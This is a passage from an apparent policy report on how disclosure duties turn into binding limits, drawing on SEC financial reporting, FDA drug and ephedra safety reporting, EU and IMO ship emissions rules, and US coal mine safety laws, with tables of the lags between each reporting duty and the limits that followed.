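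| Sarbanes-Oxley limit on auditors' consulting, July 2002 | 68 years | 1 year 8 months, from the 2000 fee rule | About 1 year 5 months |

Counting from the general law makes disclosure look almost irrelevant to the later limits. That starting point is a little unfair for foreign bribes, because nobody was collecting information about them in 1934. Counting from the narrower duty gives lags of five years or less, but it overstates the effect of disclosure. One finds these starting points by working backwards from a rule that did appear, which leaves out the many narrow reporting duties the SEC has imposed that no limit followed.

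I would put more weight on what the quick cases had in common.

In 1935, 1974 and 2000, officials asked for specific information about practices they already distrusted. Routine annual reports rarely led to limits unless there was also a targeted inquiry or a scandal.

### Why the reporting grew

Fung, Graham and Weil found in *Full Disclosure* that disclosure systems decay more often than they improve, but financial reporting grew. They think this is because some of its users are organised and have money at stake. Pension funds and other large investors need the figures, analysts earn their living from them, and stock exchanges lose business when investors stop trusting them. Accountants have a reputation to protect, although Enron showed that consulting fees can weaken that incentive. Some companies also gain from openness when their accounts look better than their rivals'.

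Labor unions have had to file financial reports since 1959, but these reports had no comparable audience. In 1997 the Labor Department received only 8,000 requests for them, although the system covered 13 million union members. The reports had changed little in forty years.

Crises gave the users of company accounts opportunities to win stronger disclosure rules. During the 1960s, conglomerates bought other companies and used generous accounting to make the combined earnings look better. After their share prices collapsed, the SEC required companies to report results for each line of business. In 1970, after 160 brokerages failed, Congress required brokers to disclose more about their management and financial stability. Without a crisis, progress was slow. Congress authorized the SEC to set uniform accounting standards in 1934, but the agency left the job to accountants, and companies did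 not have to disclose which accounting policies they used until 1963. It took about forty years to establish an authoritative standard-setting board.

Most of this growth came from additional disclosure requirements. A standard for reporting the cost of a merger limits how a company may describe the merger but does not prevent it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's prediction that scandals produce longer forms fits most of the period between 1940 and 2002, with the bribery ban as the main exception among the cases here. After the management failures of the 1970s, for example, the SEC's rules of 1978 and 1979 made companies tell shareholders whether their directors were independent, but did not require companies to have any independent directors.

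## Drug adverse-event reporting

Reports of drug side effects go to an agency that already decides which drugs companies may sell. Unlike investors reading a company's accounts, who can sell their shares but can't forbid the company to do anything, the agency can often act on what it reads without waiting for a new law. In the United States, serious warnings from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about new drugs, and withdrawals of new drugs from the market, typically come about four years after approval. Most new drug laws, by contrast, followed disasters, and the two laws that created the American approval system came before modern reporting.

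### What a report can show

An adverse event is any harm that follows the use of a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it, such as liver failure a month after a patient starts taking a new arthritis pill. Doctors and patients can voluntarily report an adverse event to FDA or to the manufacturer, which is legally required to pass the report on to FDA. In March 2026 FDA moved its drug reports into a new database, which it is building to replace separate ones for vaccines, devices, food and other products. Mintz's *FDA Flux March 2026 Newsletter* (2026) notes that the reporting duties stayed the same.

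Britain's equivalent is the Yellow Card scheme. According to TSO's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), it collected nearly 500,000 reports in its first forty years, at first only from doctors and dentists and later also from coroners, pharmacists and nurses. The review decided against making reporting compulsory, because this had not raised reporting rates in other countries. The cards were confidential, and the regulator's staff did almost all the analysis. Hardly anyone outside the regulator could use the cards to press for change, whereas factory neighbours and journalists could use the Toxics Release Inventory that way.

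Each report records a suspicion that a drug caused harm. Many cases go unreported, so if FDA receives 40 reports of heart attacks among people taking a drug, the true number could be 50 or 4,000. *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra* (Crosse 2003), testimony to Congress from the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), cites one estimate that FDA heard about less than 1 percent of the adverse events linked to dietary supplements. Also, if several million mostly elderly people take a drug, thousands of them would have had heart attacks anyway. Reports alone can't be used to calculate a rate, which requires knowing how many people took the drug and how many were harmed.

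Reports are most useful for harms that are rare and distinctive, such as liver failure in a healthy young adult. Even one report can be persuasive if the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the product and returned when the patient tried it again.

### From a cluster of reports to an order

FDA staff search the database for patterns, such as an unexpected number of liver injuries with one drug. Every quarter, FDA must publish a list of new patterns that might indicate a serious risk, called potential signals. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* stresses that listing a drug does not mean that the drug causes the harm. After evaluating a signal, FDA may conclude that there is no problem, collect more data, require a change to the label, restrict how the drug reaches patients, or suspend or end its sale. For example, a restriction may allow pharmacies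 to supply a drug only to patients who enrol in a register and have regular tests.

About two thirds of FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on individual adverse-event reports, according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 safety signals from 1986 to 2019. Only 2.9 percent of them came from population data such as hospital and insurance records, even though these records also cover people who took a drug without any trouble.

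The time from the first report of an adverse reaction to a drug's withdrawal has varied widely. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched the medical literature for the first report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal. The median gap between that report and the first withdrawal in any country was six years overall and three years for drugs launched after 1960. For 71 percent of the drugs, case reports were the best evidence available before the withdrawal.

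These medians cover only drugs that were eventually withdrawn, so they leave out every report that never led to a withdrawal. The study also found that an earlier first report did not shorten the time from report to withdrawal. Of the 462 drugs, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Doctors everywhere could read the same published cases, so the differences between countries must have come from something else, such as what each regulator could do or how it weighed a drug's benefits.

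*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* examined a smaller group of especially severe reactions, for which FDA added 13 new warnings. The warnings came a median of seven years after approval, but six appeared in the same year as the first published report and four in the following year. Most of the delay therefore came before anyone had published a case, although FDA may have had unpublished reports earlier.

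### Four years to the first safety event

The best-known measure of how often approved drugs turn out to have new risks comes from Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*. They followed all 222 new drugs that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 until February 2017, a median of 11.7 years. They counted three kinds of safety event, which differ a good deal in whom they bind:

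| Safety event | Number | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 3 | The manufacturer, which stops selling the drug |
| New boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label | 61 | The manufacturer, which has to print it |
| Safety communication from FDA to doctors and the public | 59 | Nobody |

The 123 events affected 71 drugs, or 32 percent. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. Because this period starts at approval, it includes the time before patients were harmed and doesn't measure the lag from data to rule. The study also counted events regardless of the evidence that led to them, so some may have begun with a clinical trial.

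Under the definitions used for the other histories, even a boxed warning is only a disclosure rule, because the manufacturer can still sell the drug and doctors can still prescribe it. Only the three withdrawals, about 1 percent of the drugs approved, therefore count as limits. That share is probably too low, because the study did not count restrictions on distribution, which are also limits.

Under accelerated approval, FDA accepts early signs that a drug works, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone has shown that patients live longer. Downing and colleagues found safety events about 2.2 times as frequent among drugs approved this way as among other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found at least one later safety action for 36 of 52 such cancer drugs, with a median of 2.2 years to the first. Most of these actions were ordinary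 label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable.

This pattern gives some support to the substitute expectation, in a form that the other histories don't show. A regulator that can rely on reports after approval may ask for less evidence before it. According to *Orphans in the Market*, British officials in the 1970s put more emphasis than the Americans on monitoring drugs already in use and were more flexible about proof that a drug worked. Patients may get useful drugs earlier this way, but some also experience side effects before regulators know about them.

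### Whether new powers made FDA faster

Until 2007, the FDA had far more power over a drug before approving it than afterwards. The National Academies' *Regulatory Authorities for Drug Safety*, part of a review of the American system, explains that the agency could not order a company to change a label or add a boxed warning. It had to negotiate, and companies often resisted. The FDA could threaten to take the drug off the market, but companies knew the threat was weak if some patients needed the drug. In many cases, the agency therefore had few options between doing nothing and pushing for a complete withdrawal.

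In 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which set deadlines for negotiations over drug labels and let FDA order a change if the negotiations failed. FDA could also require new studies of an approved drug, where previously it could only ask a company to promise them, and fine companies that did not comply, according to RAPS's *FDA Disputes Article*.

Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, tested whether FDA then acted sooner. They divided all 560 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 into those approved before and after 25 March 2008, and followed them to the end of 2024. They counted the same three kinds of event as Downing and colleagues and found at least one for 130 drugs, or 23 percent. Withdrawals were again rare, at 1.4 percent of drugs, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged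 After FDA Amendments Act*.

| Measure | Approved before the change | Approved after it |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in the study | 164 | 396 |
| Drugs with a safety action within five years | 34 (20.7%) | 57 (14.4%) |
| Median time to first action, among those drugs | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

The median fell by more than a year, a statistically significant difference. Across all 560 drugs, however, the time to the first action did not change significantly. After adjusting for differences between the drugs, Doernberg and colleagues estimated that this time was 0.40 times as long for the later drugs as for the earlier ones, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 1.07. Since a ratio of 1 would mean no change, the data are compatible with a large improvement or with none, and they do not show that the new powers made no difference.

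The two findings are compatible because they describe different groups. The overall comparison includes the 430 drugs on which FDA took no action, while the median covers only the 91 on which it acted within five years. The median for such a group can fall even if the regulator acts no sooner on any drug. Suppose a regulator acts on five drugs, after one, two, three, four and five years, so the median is three. Without the two slowest cases, the median would be two, even though the regulator acted no faster on the other three. Something similar could have happened here, since FDA acted early on a smaller share of the later drugs.

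A real improvement is also plausible. According to AJMC, the researchers suggested that the new deadlines and the power to order label changes could explain the earlier actions, but stressed that they had not designed the study to establish causes. Other things also changed in those years, including the kinds of drugs the FDA approved.

The study also found that, among drugs approved after October 2013, FDA took its first action much sooner on those for which it had ordered a follow-up study at approval. Such orders resemble the targeted inquiries in the company-finance cases. But FDA orders these studies when it already has doubts about a drug, and those doubts may explain the faster action. The first action took much longer for drugs against rare diseases, probably because few people take them, which makes problems harder to detect.

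### Disasters and drug laws

In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people because the manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poisonous liquid. Under the law of 1906, FDA could act only against adulterated or wrongly labelled products. It could seize the medicine because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. The deaths led Congress to pass the first American drug approval law in 1938, which required manufacturers to submit proof of safety before selling a new drug. They could start selling after 60 days unless FDA found the drug unsafe.

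Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, led to the next round of laws. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, and William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, separately linked it to severe birth defects. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that McBride had seen malformations in up to 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with the usual 1.5 percent. The German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide within days of Lenz's warning becoming public. The two doctors had made the link by noticing an unusual and very visible injury, without the help of a national reporting system.

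The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the drug's safety and would not approve it. Congress still responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to prove that a new drug was both safe and effective before FDA would approve it. The same law required them to report side effects after approval, so the United States introduced the approval requirement and the reporting duty together. International reporting began in 1968, when ten countries started pooling their reports in a World Health Organization programme described in *WHODrug*.

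In Britain, reporting came before binding regulation, as the first-step expectation predicts. The government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, to which companies voluntarily submitted new drugs, and the Yellow Card scheme followed in 1964. The Medicines Act of 1968 then made licences compulsory. Counted from the Yellow Card scheme, the adoption lag was four years and the compliance lag was seven, because the act did not take effect until 1971.

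The Yellow Cards probably did not cause the act. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* describes officials quietly debating reform even before thalidomide, and the voluntary committee had already set up most of what the act made compulsory. The thalidomide disaster explains both the reporting scheme and the law, as Bhopal partly does for toxic chemicals. The act also left thousands of older drugs on sale without further review, including Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test that some doctors suspected of causing birth defects. Officials did not finish reviewing the older drugs until 1990.

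The 2007 American law followed the withdrawal of Vioxx, a popular arthritis drug that increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. The FDA and the manufacturer, Merck, had spent more than a year negotiating over a warning on the drug's label. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after a clinical trial confirmed the danger. Case reports could hardly have settled the question, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* attributes the demand for better monitoring largely to Vioxx having stayed on sale for years despite signs of harm.

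| Law | Disaster | From disaster to law | From start of reporting to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US approval law, 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 1 year | No reporting duty yet |
| US amendments, 1962 | Thalidomide, 1961 | About 1 year | Same law |
| UK Medicines Act, 1968 | Thalidomide, 1961 | About 7 years | About 4 years, from the Yellow Card scheme |
| US amendments, 2007 | Vioxx withdrawal, 2004 | About 3 years | About 45 years, from the 1962 duty |

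An official panel recommended in 1977 that FDA should be able to require studies of approved drugs, and a bill to allow this passed the Senate in 1979 but failed in the House. The eventual law passed in 2007, partly because Congress had to pass a drug bill of some kind before the fees that companies pay FDA to review their drugs expired that autumn.

A narrower reporting duty probably contributed more to binding regulation than the side-effect reports did. In 1997 Congress required companies to tell FDA each year how the studies they had promised were progressing, and required FDA to publish a summary. According to the National Academies, the summary for 2005 listed 65 percent of the promised drug studies as "pending", meaning they were neither under way nor officially delayed. Companies had not sent in 47 percent of the progress reports due. Reformers used these figures to argue that voluntary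 promises did not work, and Congress made the studies enforceable ten years after it created the reporting duty. However, a duty to carry out a study is still procedural, and it took Vioxx to get Congress to act.

### The same stimulant under two laws

Ephedra is a Chinese herb containing ephedrine and related stimulants, which raise blood pressure and heart rate. In the 1990s, American companies sold it as a dietary supplement for weight loss, often mixed with caffeine. Under a 1994 law, they could sell it without the FDA's approval and did not have to report adverse events. To remove a supplement from the market, the FDA had to show that it presented a "significant or unreasonable risk" when people used it as the label suggested. Manufacturers of new drugs, by contrast, had to prove that they were safe before selling them.

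By June 1997, FDA had received more than 800 reports of adverse events involving products thought to contain ephedra, more than for any other supplement. Some described strokes in young adults. In August 1996, over half the members of FDA's food advisory committee had recommended taking the products off the market. FDA instead proposed to cap the dose at less than 8 milligrams per serving, forbid combinations with other stimulants, and require labels to warn against use for more than seven days.

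The proposal stalled over the quality of the reports. GAO's *Dietary Supplements* (1999) agreed that the number and seriousness of the cases justified concern, but found that the dose limit rested on 13 poorly documented reports. The studies behind the seven-day limit had found problems only after much longer use. FDA withdrew both limits in April 2000, days after concluding from the reports and the scientific literature that ephedra supplements were a significant public health hazard.

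Metabolife, which made a leading ephedra product, had 14,684 records of calls from customers describing adverse events between 1997 and 2002. GAO counted 18 heart attacks, 26 strokes, 43 seizures and 5 deaths among them. FDA had received 2,277 reports about all ephedra supplements in ten years, including 135 from Metabolife's files. Some of the company's records were hard to read or described the event in a single word, and the company had not systematically followed up the calls. If it had been required to report adverse events, it might have collected fuller records while the customers could still answer questions.

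FDA limited ephedrine in medicines before it limited similar stimulants in supplements, acting under a separate law that gave it more control over drugs. In September 2001 it barred certain over-the-counter drugs that combined ephedrine with a painkiller or another stimulant. Almost two years later, Crosse pointed out to Congress that companies could still sell ephedra with caffeine as a supplement.

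This comparison is the best evidence in the drug histories that reports lead to action fastest when the agency receiving them already has the power to act, a point that applies equally to proposals for AI incident reporting. But it is only one comparison, and the medicines and supplements differed in dose and purpose. The agency also needs the right kind of power. FDA could have moved to withdraw Vioxx's approval, but during those negotiations it needed the power to order a warning. The Doernberg study suggests that adding powers may bring only a modest benefit when an agency already has many, though FDA started from a much weaker position with supplements.

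The ban on ephedra supplements finally came after new evidence and publicity. In February 2003, Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, died after taking an ephedra product. A RAND review published the same month found only modest short-term weight loss and identified 21 serious cases with no obvious alternative explanation. Illinois banned ephedra that year, and the largest chain of supplement shops stopped selling it.

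FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) appeared on 11 February and took effect on 12 April. FDA argued that the risks outweighed the small benefits, based on ephedrine's known effects on the body, published studies and case reports taken together. It no longer tried to calculate a safe dose from the case reports, and it said that isolated reports might not have been enough on their own. The rule came eleven years after the first reports FDA counted and almost seven years after the proposal. Congress did not require supplement companies to report serious adverse events until December 2006, nearly three years after the ban.

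## Reporting with and without a planned next step: EU shipping and US coal mines

When reports about ephedrine in medicines worried FDA, it already had the power to restrict those medicines. Congress created the US Bureau of Mines in 1910 to study mining accidents but gave it no right to enter coal mines. Federal inspectors gained the power to close dangerous mines 42 years later. By contrast, the European Union told shipowners in 2015 that reporting their carbon dioxide emissions was a first step towards paying for them, and it adopted the charge eight years later. Planning the next step probably helped, but the UN's shipping agency had a similar plan and has not yet agreed on a charge.

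### The EU's plan for ships

In 2009, two climate laws set the EU's first deadline for dealing with ships. They required the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a way of covering international shipping if governments had not reached a global agreement by the end of 2011. The aim was to have a law in force by 2013. Governments reached no such agreement, and in June 2013 the Commission proposed only a reporting system.

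The European Commission's *Integrating maritime transport emissions in the EU's greenhouse gas reduction policies* (2013) set out three steps: reporting, then reduction targets for shipping, then a "market based measure" such as emissions trading. The Commission committed to very little, writing only that this approach "can be considered". It argued that any later limit would need reliable data, and that reporting might reduce emissions on its own. The company hiring a ship often pays for the fuel, so the shipowner gains little from an efficient engine unless customers can see how efficient it is. But the Commission expected reporting to cut emissions by 2 percent at most, and forecast that emissions from ships serving the EU would grow by 51 percent between 2010 and 2050.

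Campaigners thought reporting had replaced a limit on emissions. Transport & Environment's *Commission makes timid first steps towards controlling ship emissions* described the proposal as "downgraded from a market-based measure" and complained that shipowners would only have to report fuel purchases they already had to document. That was a fair reading in 2013, since the EU had missed its own deadline and proposed only a reporting requirement.

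The European Parliament and Council then adopted the reporting law, *Regulation (EU) 2015/757*, on 29 April 2015. In its preamble, lawmakers described reporting as the "first step of a staged approach" and foresaw "the pricing of those emissions at a later stage". A preamble explains an EU law but imposes no duties, and this one gave no date for the pricing. The law applied to ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. These ships made up about 55 percent of the ships calling at EU ports but produced about 90 percent of the emissions. Monitoring began on 1 January 2018, and the Commission published the first figures, ship by ship, in mid-2019.

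By then the EU had largely settled on the next step. When it revised its carbon-market law in 2018, it stated, again in a preamble, that either the UN agency or the EU should act on ships' emissions from 2023. In July 2019, about two weeks after the first figures came out, Ursula von der Leyen promised to bring shipping into the carbon market as part of her bid to lead the Commission. The figures are very unlikely to have given her the idea, but campaigners used them. That December, Transport & Environment calculated that a single container line, MSC, would rank eighth among Europe's largest carbon emitters, alongside coal-fired power stations. The Commission proposed the change in 2021, and the EU adopted it on 10 May 2023 as *Directive (EU) 2023/959*.

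### How the reports became bills

The EU's carbon market has covered power stations and factories since 2005, and ships since January 2024. The EU issues a limited number of allowances, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide, and companies must hand over enough each year to match their emissions.

The payment is calculated almost directly from the reports. A shipping company records the fuel each ship burns, calculates the resulting carbon dioxide emissions, has an independent verifier check the total, and files it in a database run by the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). EMSA's *ETS Extension to maritime* explains that the company then owes allowances for the tonnes it reported. Emissions from voyages between EU ports count in full, and those from voyages to or from ports outside the EU count at half, according to Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. The EU phased the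 payments in over three years, with the first due on 30 September 2025.

Suppose a company reports 10,000 tonnes every year, 6,000 of them from voyages between EU ports and 4,000 from voyages to and from Britain. Half of the second figure counts, so the company is liable for 8,000 tonnes:

| Year of emissions | Year of payment | Share to be covered | Allowances owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2025 | 40% | 3,200 |
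| 2025 | 2026 | 70% | 5,600 |
| 2026 | 2027 | 100% | 8,000 |

When ships joined the market, the EU also used the emissions they had reported for 2018 and 2019 to decide how much to raise the cap on the total number of allowances.

It is debatable whether this counts as a binding rule, because a shipping company can emit any amount if it buys enough allowances. For that reason, the American methane charge did not count as a limit. The EU, however, limits the number of allowances, so if a ship emits an extra tonne, another company must emit less or use a saved allowance. A second EU law, adopted in September 2023, limits ships more directly. Since January 2025, the greenhouse gases a ship emits per unit of energy it uses must be 2 percent below the 2020 average, which the EU also calculated from the reports. The required cut rises to 80 percent in 2050. If only this second law counts as a limit,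 the adoption lag is four months longer.

| Measure | Starts with | Ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | Reporting law, April 2015 | Carbon-market directive, May 2023 | 8 years |
| Data-to-rule lag | First figures, mid-2019 | Carbon-market directive, May 2023 | About 3 years 10 months |
| Compliance lag, to the first emissions that counted | Reporting law, April 2015 | January 2024 | 8 years 8 months |
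| Compliance lag, to the first payment | Reporting law, April 2015 | September 2025 | 10 years 5 months |

Measured against the 2009 plan, the EU was more than ten years late.

Interferry, a trade association for ferry operators, puts the charge at about €250 per tonne of diesel and about €1 billion a year for European ferries that carry vehicles, according to MarineLink's *Interferry Concerned Over EU Emission Reg Delays* (2026). Its members complain that lorries, which compete with them on some routes, won't face a similar carbon price until 2028 at the earliest. The EU's emissions cap is due to fall by 4.4 percent a year from 2028, but in July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing this to 3.7 percent from 2031 and 1.7 percent from 2036, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). Governments and the European Parliament still have to agree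 to the proposal.

### The same plan at the UN's shipping agency

The Kyoto Protocol left ships' emissions to a UN agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Before collecting any data, the IMO adopted one limit, a July 2011 efficiency standard for the design of new ships. In October 2016, eighteen months after the EU's reporting law, it agreed to require ships of 5,000 gross tonnage and above to report their fuel consumption, starting with 2019. The EU had hoped its own law would serve as a model, and the two systems cover many of the same ships. But the IMO does not reveal which ship each figure belongs to, so outsiders cannot use its data to single out a company as campaigners did with MSC.

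The IMO also planned three steps: collect data, analyse them, and then decide whether ships needed further measures. It adopted the first measures in June 2021, and they applied from January 2023. One was a minimum design efficiency for existing ships, which many could meet by limiting engine power they seldom used. This rule is binding, and if we count to its adoption, the IMO's lag is 4 years 8 months, much shorter than the EU's. But the rule governs a ship's design and engine settings, while the reports cover the fuel the ship burns.

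The IMO introduced ratings from A to E for actual fuel use, with baselines taken from the 2019 reports. A ship rated E, or D three years in a row, must draw up a plan to improve. It can keep sailing in the meantime, so the duty is only procedural.

The next measure, the Net-Zero Framework, would have gone much further by combining a limit on greenhouse gases per unit of energy with a charge for ships that exceeded it. The responsible committee approved the draft in April 2025, with adoption planned for October, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025). The vote was 63 to 16, and the rules were to take effect in March 2027 (Green Award's *MEPC 83* (2025)). In October, member states instead voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, after the United States and Saudi Arabia led a campaign against the framework. Adoption would have required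 a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, but a simple majority was enough to adjourn.

The extra year did not produce an agreement. In spring 2026 the committee set up a working group to look for a compromise (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026)). The group finished in November without a text, and several delegations had begun to argue that the relevant treaty does not allow mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December but did not vote on the framework. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) describes the outcome as a three-page outline and cites a Financial Times report that an American official had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported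 the framework.

The outline is weaker than the 2025 draft, which had two limits and based a ship's payment on which one it missed. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline starts with a single limit and does not set its level. Companies that miss it could also invest in projects to clean up shipping, and earn a return, instead of paying into a common fund. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the rules would enter into force in 2029 and that the first compliance period would start in January 2030. This timetable is uncertain. The IMO's secretary-general told members that the outline "is not agreed text" (The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*), and a vote on adoption could not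 come before October 2027.

If the 2030 date holds, the first limit on emissions from ships' fuel will come more than 13 years after the agreement to report fuel use. Missing data can explain little of that delay, because the main dispute is over whether ships should have to pay for their emissions, and another year of fuel reports won't resolve it. Most countries still backed the framework's central design in December, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

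Ships have become more efficient in the meantime. Gao cites IMO figures showing that emissions relative to transport capacity were 33.1 percent lower in 2025 than in 2008. Reporting can't account for most of this trend, which began a decade earlier, and owners also had reason to save fuel because it is expensive. Biofuels still made up only 1.2 percent of the fuel ships reported.

### Five disasters and five mining laws

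On 6 December 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 coal miners in what is still the worst mining disaster in American history. Thirteen days later another explosion killed 239 at the Darr mine in Pennsylvania. That year 3,242 American coal miners died at work. The states were responsible for mine safety, and their laws varied a great deal.

Congress responded in May 1910 by creating the Bureau of Mines to investigate the causes of accidents and publish its findings. The act expressly barred the Bureau from inspecting or supervising mines in the states, so its engineers could enter a mine only with the owner's permission. The Bureau is a disclosure regime in a loose sense, because it had no power to require the information it published.

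Congress then strengthened federal law in stages, usually after a disaster:

| Law | What it added | Disaster shortly before | Deaths | Time from disaster to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1910 | A bureau to study accidents | Monongah, West Virginia, December 1907 | 362 | 2 years 5 months |
| May 1941 | The right to enter and inspect mines | Bartley, West Virginia, January 1940 | 91 | 1 year 4 months |
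| August 1947 | A safety code that nobody could enforce | Centralia, Illinois, March 1947 | 111 | Just over 4 months |
| July 1952 | Power to close dangerous mines | West Frankfort, Illinois, December 1951 | 119 | Under 7 months |
| December 1969 | Full standards, with fines | Farmington, West Virginia, November 1968 | 78 | 13 months |

Bartley was the first of several explosions in 1940. Two of the others, in Ohio and Pennsylvania, killed 72 and 63.

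The 1941 law let inspectors publish what was wrong with a particular mine, but not order the owner to fix it. The 1947 code lapsed after a year. In 1952 Congress wrote enforceable safety rules, and inspectors could order miners out if they were in imminent danger or if the owner failed to correct a violation in time. The 1952 law exempted mines with fewer than 15 people underground and imposed no fines for breaking the safety rules themselves. It dealt mainly with explosions, fires and other accidents that killed many miners at once, although most miners who died were killed one or two at a time, often by falling rock. President Truman complained when he signed it that it fell short of what he had asked for.

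Congress extended the rules to small mines in 1966, although no disaster of comparable scale had just occurred. The 1969 law also covered surface mines, required at least four full inspections of every underground mine each year, and set the first federal limit on miners' exposure to coal dust, which causes black lung disease.

| Measure | Starts with | Ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | Bureau created, May 1910 | 1952 law | 42 years 2 months |
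| Data-to-rule lag | Bureau's first publications on coal dust, 1911 | 1952 law | About 41 years |
| Compliance lag | Bureau created, May 1910 | First rules under the 1952 law | About 42 years |
| Adoption lag, to full standards | Bureau created, May 1910 | 1969 law | 59 years 7 months |

Disasters alone did not force Congress to act. Explosions killed 263 miners at Dawson, New Mexico, in 1913 and 195 at Mather, Pennsylvania, in 1928. Each killed more people than any of the four disasters that preceded the later laws, but neither led to a federal safety law. One reason was constitutional. As late as 1936, the Supreme Court held that mining was a local activity beyond Congress's power to regulate trade between the states, and it began to take a broader view only in 1937. For more than half of the 42 years, then, Congress probably could not have set safety rules for the states' coal mines.

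The US lag is much shorter if it is counted from 1941, when federal inspectors could first report on individual mines. Congress adopted enforceable rules 11 years and 2 months later. That is still slower than the EU's eight years, but much closer to it than the 42 years counted from the earlier starting point.

### What the Bureau's findings changed

The Bureau did find a way to contain coal dust explosions before any of the later laws. Many mine operators doubted that coal dust could explode without gas in the mine, so in 1911 the Bureau set off a dust explosion in its experimental mine near Pittsburgh in front of operators and miners. Its engineers later showed that spreading powdered limestone through the tunnels would stop such explosions from traveling, and they settled on a minimum of 65 percent incombustible material in the dust.

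Some companies adopted the method voluntarily, and some states made it compulsory in the 1920s. Utah did so only after an explosion at Castle Gate killed 172 men in 1924. The Bureau also tested explosives and lamps for safety and trained rescue crews.

Deaths at work fell from about 3.9 per thousand coal miners in 1910 to about 1.3 in 1950, two years before the first enforceable federal rules. The Bureau presumably deserves some of the credit, but state laws, unions and machinery also changed in this period, and new compensation laws made accidents expensive for employers. The fall still makes it hard to argue that the Bureau's work was useless without enforcement.

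The Centralia mine shows how little a published finding could achieve when the owner ignored it. State and federal inspectors had reported dangerous amounts of coal dust there for years. In March 1946 four officers of the local union wrote to the governor of Illinois, begging him to "please save our lives". The mine blew up a year later, killing 111 people, including three of the four officers. The owner and the state had both known about the dust, and the state had not used its power to act.

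In federal law, the findings mainly affected what Congress required once it was ready to act. In 1946 the Bureau wrote a safety code for mines that the government had taken over during a strike. Congress drew on that code, including its 65 percent rule, in 1952, about four decades after the Bureau's first test explosions of dust. Similarly, a stronger mine-safety bill that President Johnson sent to Congress in September 1968 made no progress until the Farmington explosion two months later.

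### How much the plan mattered

The EU designed its shipping reports with a future price on emissions in mind, so they already identified a responsible company for each ship and came with an independent check. When the EU decided to charge for emissions, it could therefore start counting them within eight months. By contrast, the Bureau's accident studies before 1941 explained why mines exploded but did not give it a systematic way to identify which mines were about to explode.

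The plan explains at most part of the difference between the two cases. The EU already had a carbon market that covered other industries, and shipping was the only form of transport outside its climate commitments, so adding ships was an obvious extension even if the preamble had not announced it. In 1910 Congress had no federal system of workplace safety to extend and doubtful authority to build one, and the mining industry employed more than 700,000 people. The two cases are also a century apart and concern different kinds of harm. Ships' emissions have no named victims or date, unlike a mine explosion, so disasters could not have determined how quickly shipping was regulated, as they did for mines.

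The IMO is a better comparison because the industry, the period and many of the ships are the same. It also described reporting as the first of three steps, but it has not yet adopted a charge. The obvious difference is how the two bodies make decisions. EU governments can pass a climate law by a weighted majority vote, which binds even those that voted against it. At the IMO, opponents have twice prevented a final vote on the framework, and the most powerful of them can threaten other members' trade. A plan seems to help a body that is able to carry it out, but it does not guarantee enough votes to adopt the next step.

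Plans also differ in how much they leave to later lawmakers. The 2009 laws gave the Commission a deadline for proposing something, and the EU missed the target. The 2015 preamble named a next step without a date. The 2023 directive included the increases from 40 to 70 to 100 percent, so they needed no further vote. The strongest plan would put the limit into the reporting law itself, to begin on a fixed date unless the legislature cancels it. Neither the EU nor the IMO tried this. The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments did something similar by requiring permits to contain equivalent limits if EPA missed a deadline, but by then Congress had already decided to regulate.

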